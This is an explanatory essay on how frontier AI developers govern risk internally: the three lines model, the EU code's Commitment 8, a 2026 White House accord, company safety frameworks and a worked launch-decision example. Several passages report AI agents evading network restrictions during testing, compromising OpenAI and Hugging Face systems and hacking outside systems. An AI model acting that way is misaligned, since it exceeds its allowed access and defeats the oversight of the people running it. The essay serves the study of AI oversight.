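# How AI developers govern themselves internally and report to the outside world

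## What internal governance means in an AI company

Internal governance is how a company settles what it will do, who may decide it, and who checks the decision. In an AI company, these decisions include whether to train a model, who may use it, and whether to release it and on what terms. They matter most at frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Researchers and governments worry that these models carry catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of very large harm, such as mass casualties from a weapon that a model helped someone build, or people losing control over AI systems. Much of the protection against such harm depends on choices that people make inside these companies, often well before any customer or official sees the model.

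### From a plan to a running model

To plan a frontier model, managers set aside money and computing power, decide how large the training run will be, and have researchers try out ideas on smaller models. During training, software adjusts a vast set of numbers, the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Staff then test the model, often use it inside the company, and release it as an app, as a paid service that other software can use, or, at some companies, as weights to download. After release, the company monitors how people use the model and keeps improving it, for instance by connecting it to new tools.

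Each of these stages requires a decision. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) borrows from aviation and nuclear power and puts most of the risk work at the beginning. It argues that before a training run starts, a developer should set how much risk it will accept, work out which test results would show that the risk exceeds that level, and prepare the matching safeguards. Scaling laws, which relate computing power to performance, help the developer estimate in advance which of those limits the new model will cross. The paper recommends starting this early because some safeguards, such as protecting the weights against theft, take a long time to build, and because a team that waits until just before launch has to work under the pressure of a release date. The first decision is therefore whether to begin the run, at what size, and with which protections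 already in place.

Once training is under way, a developer has to decide whether to continue if interim tests show more capability than anyone expected. Campos and colleagues point out that a model could slip out of control while it is still in training, and events in 2026 give them some support. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts the findings of a panel set up by the UN General Assembly. Between May and July, the panel found, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) got around network restrictions in OpenAI's internal training and security tests. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule about product launches would not have applied, because all of this happened during training and testing.

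Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it. The company has to decide which staff can use the model, for which tasks, and what it may access while it works. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) treats internal deployment as a stage that needs its own governance. This stage is easy to overlook because there is no launch date by which the company must settle these questions.

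The decision that outsiders notice is whether to release a model. The company can release it fully, withhold it, delay it, or offer it only to selected customers. After release, new tools and better instructions can make the model more capable without further training. Test results from launch day then become outdated, and someone must decide whether to tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model.

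Rosenbacke and colleagues call a release the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. By then, people in the company have chosen which training environments to filter, which tests to run, and which incidents to dismiss as minor. A sign-off on launch day relies on evidence shaped by those earlier choices.

### Technology, strategy and organisational capacity

The things a frontier developer has to govern fall into three areas.

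Technology covers the tests for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards on the model, and the security of its weights. No single safeguard is reliable, so developers layer them, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes. They add some during training and others at deployment, and they continue monitoring after release, so that one failure does less damage. These layers depend on weight security, because someone who steals the weights can run them on other machines without the company's filters and monitoring. Important governance questions include who sets the pass mark for a test and who may waive a failure.

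Strategy covers when to build something bigger, when to hold back, and how to respond to a rival. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the industry must improve frontier capabilities more slowly. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction right. None of them thought one company could do it alone. A developer that pauses while the others continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and the world might be no safer. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public as meaning that the company will not slow down on its own.

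This argument has some merit, but it is narrower than it seems. It applies to the overall pace of the race, not to whether a company should release a particular model whose safeguards have just failed a test, which is entirely the company's decision. It is also convenient for the people who would lose out from a pause. Internal governance has to settle who may treat a rival's launch as a reason to accept more risk, and who may object.

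Organisational capacity means people, money, authority and culture. Safety plans tend to be technical, but they also need an organisation that can carry them out. *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* makes this point about one popular plan, which is to use weaker AI to find ways of making stronger AI behave as intended. Leaders need a concrete idea of how their organisation will carry out such a plan. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that boards check for authority to pause, money to sustain the delay, and consequences for anyone who bypasses the rules. He would have the finance chief model a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch, to find out whether pausing would itself cause a financial crisis.

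Culture is harder to test. Campos and colleagues describe how managers at each level have an incentive to pass good news upwards, so senior executives may receive only a small fraction of the information relevant to a risk. Even if a company's tests are excellent, its chief executive may never hear about the bad results.

### Who holds power in a company

Shareholders, or stockholders in American law, own a company and normally elect its board of directors. According to Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, the board sets strategic priorities, is responsible for overseeing risk, and can replace senior executives. Management, led by the chief executive, runs the business from day to day. It hires staff, spends money, trains models and launches products, and it gives the board most of its information.

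The law also shapes what directors should aim for. Most large American companies register in Delaware, where the ultimate purpose of a board's decisions in an ordinary corporation is stockholder value. A for-profit company can instead be a public benefit corporation. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the directors of such a company to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its founding document. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its public benefit as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

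In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter to illustrate the purpose of a public benefit corporation. The offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duty to stockholders by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police a public square. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken that concern into account.

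The form permits caution but does much less to compel it. A director who makes an informed and disinterested decision satisfies the duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it, which is a low bar. Only stockholders, not members of the public, can sue to enforce the balance, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. For a company of Anthropic's size, $2 million is a tiny stake, so many investors could bring a case, but winning it would be hard.

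The courts have so far given directors of public benefit corporations discretion. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) describes the first ruling on these directors' duties, issued on 29 July 2026. Stockholders objected to a financing that would let investors raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. The judge confirmed that directors must balance interests and need not simply get stockholders the best price, and dismissed the claims. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* refers to its board's "legal latitude", which is about right. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told Ortutay that the real test comes if the public benefit becomes costly.

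### Two problems to solve

Sharma describes how cost and caution conflict when a launch is running late. Sales staff have promised customers delivery, and the company has reserved computing capacity. The safety team wants more testing, the sales team wants the release, and the finance chief expects a shortfall for the quarter. Computing commitments can be very large, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's at roughly $800 billion.

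The managers who gain from speed also judge whether the model is safe enough, which is a conflict of interest. Even honest people can misjudge safety in this position, because test results are often ambiguous and people under a deadline tend to interpret them in whatever way lets them meet it. Campos and colleagues therefore want to separate the executives who make risk decisions from the experts who advise and challenge them. Other industries build this separation into the three lines model, which divides risk work among those who run an activity, those who advise and challenge them, and internal auditors who check both. The drawback is that the people who know a model best are usually those who built it, and Campos and colleagues concede that internal auditors may lack the expertise to assess technical risks.

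The other problem is that outsiders lack information that developers have. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues argue that frontier developers, who have far-reaching access to up-to-date information about their own systems, should report the safety-critical part of it to government, industry and civil society. Without such reports, an official or a journalist sees only the finished product and whatever the company chose to publish. Even the amount of risk a company accepts can be hard to see, because, as Campos and colleagues note, developers set it implicitly through the safeguards they pick, in a way that most outsiders cannot interpret. OpenAI supports sharing information, at least in principle, and in *A blueprint for a federal framework* it calls for governments, researchers, businesses and the public to have reliable information about how companies develop, evaluate and deploy frontier AI.

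Full disclosure would not solve the problem either, since some details would help attackers or competitors. The company itself may also sometimes fail to understand what is happening inside it. In the OpenAI incident, engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. If an outsider had asked OpenAI in June whether anything was wrong, the company could have given a sincere but mistaken answer.

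The two problems make each other worse. If outsiders cannot see the evidence, they cannot correct a company's biased judgement, and a company that judged well cannot easily prove it.

### Controls, assurance and safety frameworks

The remedies use some terms from auditing. The Institute of Internal Auditors' standard definition of a control is any action that management, the board or others take to manage risk and make the organisation more likely to meet its goals. Examples include a test before release, a filter on a model's answers, a rule about who may open the file with the weights, and a required second signature. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that the technical ability to stop a system offers little protection unless someone has the information, authority, independence and time to use it.

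Assurance means that someone independent of the work has confirmed, with evidence, that the controls exist and function. If a company promises to test whether each model can help someone develop biological weapons, the test is the control. Someone outside the testing team provides assurance by confirming that the team tested the right version of the model and that the result reached whoever approved the release.

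Developers usually make this promise in a safety framework, a published policy on how they assess and limit catastrophic risks from their models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A typical framework names capability thresholds, such as the ability to give a novice real help with a biological weapon, and sets out the security and safeguards the company must have in place once a model reaches them. All twelve contain something on accountability. Nine state conditions for halting a deployment, but only eight do so for halting development.

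### From promises to law

In 2023, AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and the first safety framework appeared as a pilot that September. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published safety policies around the time of the UK's AI Safety Summit later that year, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

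At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies made the practice a common pledge. Sixteen of them, from several continents and including Zhipu.ai of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below the thresholds it had set.

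The text also addressed both problems above. On accountability, the companies promised to develop and keep reviewing internal governance frameworks, and to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to them. On transparency, they promised to report publicly on how they carry out the commitments, and to explain how, if at all, outsiders help assess the risks and the company's adherence. They could withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society. Each company decides for itself whether these exceptions apply, although it has a commercial interest in the decision. Companies that withhold information from the public should still share more with trusted parties such as their home governments.

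An early commentary, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, welcomed the pledge but doubted it would change much. It complained that the text did not address internal deployment, and that people paid almost no attention to what existing frameworks contained or whether companies followed them. The first complaint is a little harsh, since the signatories did agree to assess risks across a model's whole life, including before and during training where appropriate. The second has held up better, since the commitments include no way to check compliance and no penalties. By December 2025, four more companies had signed, bringing the total to twenty, and METR could find twelve published frameworks.

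Binding rules followed the voluntary pledges that companies made in Seoul. In 2025 the European Union's AI Act began to apply to developers of general-purpose models, with a code of practice to explain what it requires of them. California passed Senate Bill 53 the same year. Since January 2026 it has required large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, so those that ignore their own frameworks now break the law.

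## How responsibility for risk is divided inside the company

California's law requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. To do that, a company needs someone to run the tests and judge the results, and someone else with enough authority to object. Most proposals for dividing this work at AI companies start from the three lines model.

### A model that spread through banking

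Nobody is sure where the three lines of defense model came from. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) mentions theories that trace it to the military, sport and quality control. In 1999 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for supervising banks, suggested a similar approach. The first explicit mentions of the model probably date from 2003. It became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–08, when regulators began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors from 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it.

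AI companies were an exception. Schuett found no sign of the model in the public filings of the big technology companies in 2023, although they all seemed to have internal auditors. Smaller labs did not seem to use it either.

In the Institute of Internal Auditors' 2020 version of the three lines model, the first line is the managers who run an activity, the second is the experts who advise them, and the third is internal audit. The board of directors sits above all three lines, and outside assessors are separate from them.

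### Who sits in each line

An AI developer's first line is its research and product teams. Schuett proposes that responsibility start with whoever leads a single research project or product, and rise through middle managers to one executive, such as the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer. Splitting the top job between two executives tends to dilute responsibility. The first line identifies risks, estimates how likely and how serious they are, and reduces them, for instance by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. The second line gives it policies, templates and advice. The first line produces the model, the safeguards and regular reports to the board on how much risk remains. It also makes the decisions, so a research or product executive can normally hold a model back unless the chief executive objects.

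Responsibility for a model's risk goes to the people who know the model best and can change it, even though they also have the most to gain from ignoring the risk. If a separate department were responsible, engineers could treat safety as that department's problem.

The second line consists of a risk management team and usually the legal and compliance team. A chief risk officer leads the risk team and reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The second line supplies knowledge that the builders in the first line may lack, such as how to test for a dangerous capability or what European law requires. It drafts policies, trains staff and advises on hard cases. It also monitors how well the first line manages risk, using figures such as the number of incidents. It needs the first line's test results and incident reports for this, and it turns them into its own assessment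 for management and the board.

Schuett puts lawyers in the second line if they only give opinions, and in the first if they have to make sure the company complies and have the power to do it.

Schuett leans against using a safety research team as the second line, because such teams rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management. Schuett's sample organisation chart places the head of alignment, who leads research on making models behave as intended, in the first line under the chief scientific officer. Another reason to keep the two apart is that safety researchers often build the filters and training methods that the second line has to judge, so they would be assessing their own work.

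Internal audit is the third line. Its head, the chief audit executive, reports to the board's audit committee. Internal auditors interview research leads, attend development meetings and look for flaws in the company's policies. They can also hire outside auditors, or a red team, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. The internal auditors report their findings to directors, who mostly work part-time and would otherwise depend on what executives tell them.

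In this scheme, a chief risk officer in the second line can challenge a release, and an auditor in the third can report that the company ignored its own rules, but only management or the board can stop the release. The scheme therefore depends heavily on bad news from both lines reaching the board. A company could give its chief risk officer the power to block releases, but the officer would then share responsibility for every release that went ahead and might find it harder to criticise one afterwards.

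### Naming an owner and fixing the rule in advance

Campos and colleagues draw the same division between deciding and challenging, but say more about how the managers should decide. They would give each risk an owner, a senior manager who answers for it. Schuett's first line divides responsibility by product and research project. An owner for biological weapons risk would instead track that risk across every model the company builds, which helps when a risk spans several products.

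The company lists the owners of its risks in a risk register that all employees can consult. For each risk, the register gives the level before and after safeguards, the measurements the company tracks, and a plan with deadlines and resources. A committee of senior managers makes the main risk decisions, and an escalation process quickly brings urgent changes to the committee.

These managers work within the company's risk tolerance, the level of risk it accepted before training. To apply it, the company picks a key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill, and a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. Each indicator has a threshold. If the model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards must reach the control threshold. Fixing any two of the risk tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determines the third.

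In a hypothetical example from Campos and colleagues, a company must maintain a specified level of cybersecurity once its model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. This is meant to keep the risk of about $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. If the company cannot reach that level of cybersecurity, it must pause development until it can.

A rule like this works partly like a veto, because the chief risk officer only has to show that the score has reached the threshold rather than persuade anyone that a launch is unwise. Someone still has to choose the thresholds, and Campos and colleagues concede that linking a test score to real-world harm remains difficult.

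Campos and colleagues' scheme also includes culture and transparency, which are not separate lines in Schuett's. Staff several levels below the executives create many of the risks and are often the first to notice them. Campos and colleagues want these staff to be able to report problems without fear of retaliation, as aviation tries to ensure. They also want each company to disclose how it has divided responsibilities, so that outsiders can judge the arrangement.

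### What Europe's code requires

The European Union has put something close to the three lines model into its official code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can follow the code to meet the AI Act's requirements or show in another way that they comply, and the European Commission could start enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026.

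Commitment 8 of the code's safety chapter covers the division of responsibility. It applies to developers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Each company must assign four responsibilities:

- **Oversight:** supervising how the company assesses and reduces these risks.
- **Ownership:** managing the risks, and the response to any serious incident.
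- **Support and monitoring:** helping the owners and keeping watch on how they do the work.
- **Assurance:** telling the board, or another independent body, whether the company's measures are adequate.

The company divides these responsibilities among its board, its executives and its operational teams, along with internal and external assurance providers if it has them. A company that adopts the code's model arrangement can presume that it has divided responsibility well enough. In that arrangement, a board committee oversees risk management. Executives who run research or product development own the risks and delegate parts of the job to operational managers. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development, supports and monitors this work. A head of internal audit or someone similar provides assurance. Smaller companies can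 use a simpler version.

The code's model arrangement is very close to Schuett's scheme, but they differ on who assesses the risks. Schuett has the first line do it with help from the second, while the code gives the work to the second-line executive responsible for support and monitoring. Under the code, the people who want the AI model to pass no longer test it, but the second line then has to defend its own tests.

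The code also calls for people with these responsibilities to have suitable staff, money, information and computing power. Thorough testing of a large model takes chips that researchers would like to use for training, and a risk team without its own allocation has to ask them for a share. The code sets no minimum amounts and states only that the resources should suit the risks, which leaves a company considerable room to provide too little.

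Under Commitment 8, companies should also promote a healthy risk culture, in which staff can challenge decisions and incentives do not reward excessive risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as if by an imaginary developer, groups responsibilities, resources and culture under the heading of risk responsibility. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter as a whole set a minimum standard far beyond what the industry was doing.

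### The four layers of the White House accord

The United States has a shorter and looser scheme. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond test environments, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

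Each company promised four layers of controls and audits. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the wording.

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies must also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
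2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from internal and external auditors. It also makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

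The accord's four layers can look like the three lines with one added, but they do not match up that way.

| Job | Three lines model | EU Commitment 8, model arrangement | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own the risk and run the controls | First line: research and product managers | Executives who run research or product development | Layer 1, with no named owner |
| Advise and challenge the owners | Second line: chief risk officer, risk and legal teams | An executive with no research or product role | No clear equivalent |
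| Check independently from inside | Third line: internal audit | Internal audit or equivalent | Layer 2 in part |
| Check from outside | Outside assessors, beyond the three lines | Outside assessors, as appropriate | Layer 3 |
| Oversee | Board | Board committee or another independent body | Layer 4 |

The accord's main gap is that it includes no adviser to challenge decisions before the company makes them. The internal team and the external auditor both check whether controls work as intended. But a filter that stops nine out of ten dangerous requests may work as intended and still be far too weak for the model behind it. None of the four layers gives anyone the job of pointing this out or arguing that the company should wait.

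The role of the internal team is also unclear. It checks the controls, as an auditor would, but it also makes sure the company makes repairs, which is normally a manager's job. The team will therefore have to judge repairs it helped organise. The fourth layer mentions internal auditors, but no other layer creates them, so the accord may mean this same team.

The accord is firmer than Commitment 8 in one respect, since every signatory promises to bring in an outside assessor. However, it does not define who qualifies or what independence means, which Desai (2026) criticises in *Schellman CEO*. Desai's company sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter standards, but the criticism is fair, because an assessor that helped design a company's controls could audit them without breaking the accord.

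### Dates without penalties

The September text had no timetable. On 3 December the six companies met the administration's AI task force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and agreed on dates. By then SpaceX had replaced xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on the list. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out what each company has to do.

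By 31 December 2026:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls.

By 31 January 2027:

- have minimum internal standards for those controls in place;
- aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, uses the verb "aim" for the board meeting. This makes the meeting the least firm of the five promises, although the board is the only body in the scheme that can overrule the chief executive.

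The timetable's order is also awkward, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to check against. Stan points out that the timetable sets no deadline for auditors to finish. The committee could therefore meet in January, find that the company has a team, an auditor and a set of standards, and declare it compliant before anyone has tested any of its controls.

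*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that a company that misses a date faces no penalty under the accord. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later. For now, a company that falls behind mainly risks embarrassment, and only if someone outside finds out.

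### A test result nine days before launch

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in nine days. Its framework sets a threshold for biological weapons at a score of 60% on a set of laboratory planning tasks. If a model reaches that score, the company's filter must stop at least 99% of testers' attempts to get dangerous answers. The filter currently stops 96%. The head of product is responsible for both the launch and this risk. The chief risk officer reports to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee.

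A tester gets a score of 57%, with a margin of error of plus or minus five points. Under the company's escalation rule, any result whose margin of error includes the threshold goes to the risk owner and the chief risk officer on the same day, so both see the same number at the same time.

The head of product has a reasonable case, because the score is below 60% and some of the tasks may resemble questions in the training data, which would make the model look more capable than it is. The chief risk officer's team asks how hard the testers tried and learns that the model had one attempt at each task and no search tool. Campos and colleagues want tests to estimate the upper limit of a model's abilities, with as much effort as a real attacker would make. The risk team has its own computing power, so it reruns the test with ten attempts and a search tool.

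With six days left, the new score is 64%. The rule now applies, and the filter falls short. The head of product proposes to launch on time and improve the filter within a month. The chief risk officer sends a written objection to the chief executive and the chair of the risk committee.

The committee meets by video call four days before the launch. It has the proposal, the objection and the raw test results. Internal audit doesn't have time for a full audit, but it can confirm that the testers used the version due for release and that nobody has changed the threshold since planning. The directors order a delay until the filter meets the standard. If they had sided with the head of product, the company would have broken its own framework, and the minutes would have shown who approved that.

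A better test might show that the model was never much help to anyone trying to make a weapon, and that the company lost several weeks of revenue to an unnecessary delay. But if a company never has a false alarm like this, its thresholds are probably too high.

In a second version of this example, the chief risk officer reports to the head of product, and everything else is the same. The tester again gets 57%. The head of product reads the risk team's note first, points out that the score is below the 60% threshold, and asks for the rerun to wait until after the launch, when computing power will be easier to find. The chief risk officer could insist on an earlier rerun, but the head of product sets the officer's pay and budget, and the score is in fact below the threshold. The chief executive receives a summary that reads "below threshold, monitoring continues", and the board sees nothing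 unusual. Three weeks later, when millions of people are already using the model, the rerun gives 64%, which is above the threshold.

Nobody in this version has lied or broken a written rule. The second line still exists, with the same staff and skills, but its doubts reach the board only if the head of product passes them on. Internal audit reports to the board separately and could uncover what happened, though probably months later. Commitment 8's model arrangement does not fully prevent this problem. It bars the executive who monitors risk from running product development, but a company could still have that executive report to someone who does, without giving them a direct route to the board.

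The accord would work better here than its brief text suggests, because its board committee receives reports from the teams that run the controls. The tester's 57% could therefore reach directors without going through the head of product. That would help only if the committee met within the nine days and had someone to explain why 57% was worrying.

A real company may have had a similar problem. On the day of the accord, Basu notes, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, staff warned of the danger, but no one had both the power and the will to act.

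### The model's record and its critics

One objection to the three lines model is that banks had risk managers and auditors before the 2008 financial crisis, and some already used versions of the model. Schuett accepts that widespread failures of risk management helped cause the crisis. In 2013 the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the model had given banks a misplaced sense of security. It found that responsibilities were blurred, that risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people making money, and that much of the system had become box-ticking.

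Schuett summarises a similar diagnosis from the researchers Arndorfer and Minto. Banks rewarded the first line for profit more than for caution. Second-line staff worked so closely with the first line that they could adopt its attitudes, and they often lacked the expertise to challenge it. The quality of internal audit depended on the individuals in it. Others worry that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. All of these problems could occur at an AI company, and the second version of the invented launch depends on two of them.

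One objection to dividing responsibility for risk is that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is", as Davies and Zhivitskaya put it. Engineers may take fewer precautions because they expect the risk team to catch mistakes, while the risk team assumes that the engineers have done their part. Schuett replies that companies already have such gaps, and that assigning responsibilities systematically should expose some of them. That is plausible only if the assignment is strict. Two teams can't easily leave a job to each other if a register names one person for each risk, but a chart that only sorts teams into three groups could make the confusion worse.

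Box-ticking is harder to deal with. Campos and colleagues argue that risk management can become purely performative without regular independent checks. But audits can become box-ticking too, if auditors confirm that a form exists without asking whether anyone used it. Each extra check also takes time, and people under a deadline are tempted to treat it as a formality. A rough way to test the system is to ask whether the second line has ever changed the terms or date of a launch. If it never has, either the first line is remarkably careful or the second line isn't seriously challenging its decisions.

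Some critics have proposed adding more lines. Arndorfer and Minto suggested a fourth for banks, made up of government supervisors and external auditors who would work closely with internal audit. Opponents reply that extra lines make the scheme too complicated. The idea has appeal for overseeing AI companies because a supervisor would have powers that a hired auditor lacks. The White House accord adds an outside auditor but no supervisor.

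There is very little evidence on whether the three lines model reduces risk, and as of 2023, Schuett found no high-quality study of the question. A study of the 500 largest companies in Denmark linked first- and second-line practices to better financial performance, but that is not the same as lower risk, and well-run companies may do well at both. The effect is hard to study because researchers cannot easily assign companies to different structures at random, and no two companies apply the model in the same way. Schuett treats past scandals as weak evidence against the model and its popularity as weak evidence for it. Popularity deserves even less weight than that, since regulators were recommending the model.

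Defenders often say that the banks that failed had applied the model badly. This may be true, but blaming every failure on bad application makes it impossible for any failure to count against the model. The defence is more convincing when defenders name the faults in advance. Critics found faults in banks involving pay, status, expertise and access to information, and a board can check for each of these before anything goes wrong.

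Of these, expertise may be the hardest for an AI company to fix. Relatively few people can tell whether a test of a frontier model was thorough enough, and many of them work on the research teams whose models need testing. A developer can move some of them into the second line, but they will be judging former colleagues, perhaps ones they hope to work with again. The developer also has to pay them as much as it pays the people building the next model, or the best of them will return to research.

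## How decisions to train, use and release a model are made

Risk experts can influence a model only if the company has to hear them before it decides, so a frontier developer needs a procedure for consulting them before it starts training a model, before its staff rely on it, and before customers get it. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic described a delay at each of these points. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. It had also postponed some launches because its misuse filters were not good enough, and restricted staff use of another model while testing continued. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) applies the six-week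 delay to the public release instead. Lotz's version fits the stated reason better, because weights can be stolen as soon as training produces them.

Amodei presented these delays as voluntary. A company that chose to wait once could decide against it next time, so it matters how the company makes these decisions and whether anything obliges it to wait again.

### From trigger to record

A release decision usually starts when a team has a finished model it wants to launch. A model that improves after launch needs another trigger for assessment. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute (a combined measure of computing power and efficiency) or six months of improvements since training. According to the changelog in the company's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the previous interval of three months had pushed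 teams to test often at the expense of testing well.

Next, the company gathers evidence about what the model can do and how well the safeguards hold. It can fix the tests and pass marks in advance, or ask its experts to argue from the best available evidence that the model is safe enough. Anthropic moved towards arguments in 2024, because fixed tests go out of date and can miss new dangers. The drawback is that outsiders can tell less easily that an argument has failed than that a score is above, say, 60%. Anthropic (2026) concluded in its log of policy updates that February that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

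Experts then turn the evidence into a recommendation. At Anthropic, specialists draft the risk assessment and colleagues look for gaps in it. The decision-makers receive the colleagues' criticism along with the draft, even if the specialists disagree with it.

Someone with authority can then approve, refuse or delay the launch, limit the model to a few vetted customers, or order stronger safeguards.

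Anyone who thinks a decision to release a model is wrong needs a way to challenge it before the launch, and companies' published procedures give little detail on this. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the policy, but an employee who thinks a decision was reckless even though it followed every rule has no breach to report. To be effective, an appeal would also have to suspend the launch, because a company cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded.

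The last step is to record the evidence, the objections, the decision and who made it. Without this record, nobody can later tell an honest misjudgement from an ignored warning. At Anthropic, the record goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors, but only after management has approved the assessment.

### Who decides at different developers

Anthropic gives the final decision to two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, checks major contracts against it, and monitors whether it has enough resources. This gives one employee a lot of power and combines jobs that the three lines model keeps apart, since the officer helps make the decisions and also receives complaints about them. If a complaint concerns the officer's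 conduct, at least one recipient must be a director. The policy does not settle what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates advising from deciding more clearly. A Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, and can do so without waiting for the group. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

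Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk from a model is acceptable, for models that reach one of its critical capability levels. The company can release such a model only if an internal governance body finds the safety case adequate. An earlier version named the AGI Safety Council as one example of such a body. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), a leadership team received the assessment of remaining risk and could approve the model, ask for more testing or require more safeguards.

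None of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 came from a Chinese company. The closest Chinese equivalent is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by the state-backed developer Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI. It sorts models into three zones. Developers can deploy green-zone models as usual, with continued monitoring. Yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and developers should suspend development or deployment of red-zone models. The framework specifies these responses more clearly than it specifies who must carry them out.

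| Developer and version | Recommends | Decides | Can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Specialists who draft the risk assessment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, through its general powers; board and trust must approve in one special case |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | Board |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Teams that prepare the safety case | An internal governance body | No separate body named |
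| Meta, 2025 | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | No separate body named |

In all four companies, people who answer to management make the decision. The board gets involved afterwards, if at all, so a director who wants to stop a launch has to find out about it in time.

If Anthropic's management wants to proceed largely because the model adds little to the risk that other companies' models already create, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report. This extra check is sensible because a company can nearly always point to a rival that seems worse.

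### What Anthropic promises and what it recommends

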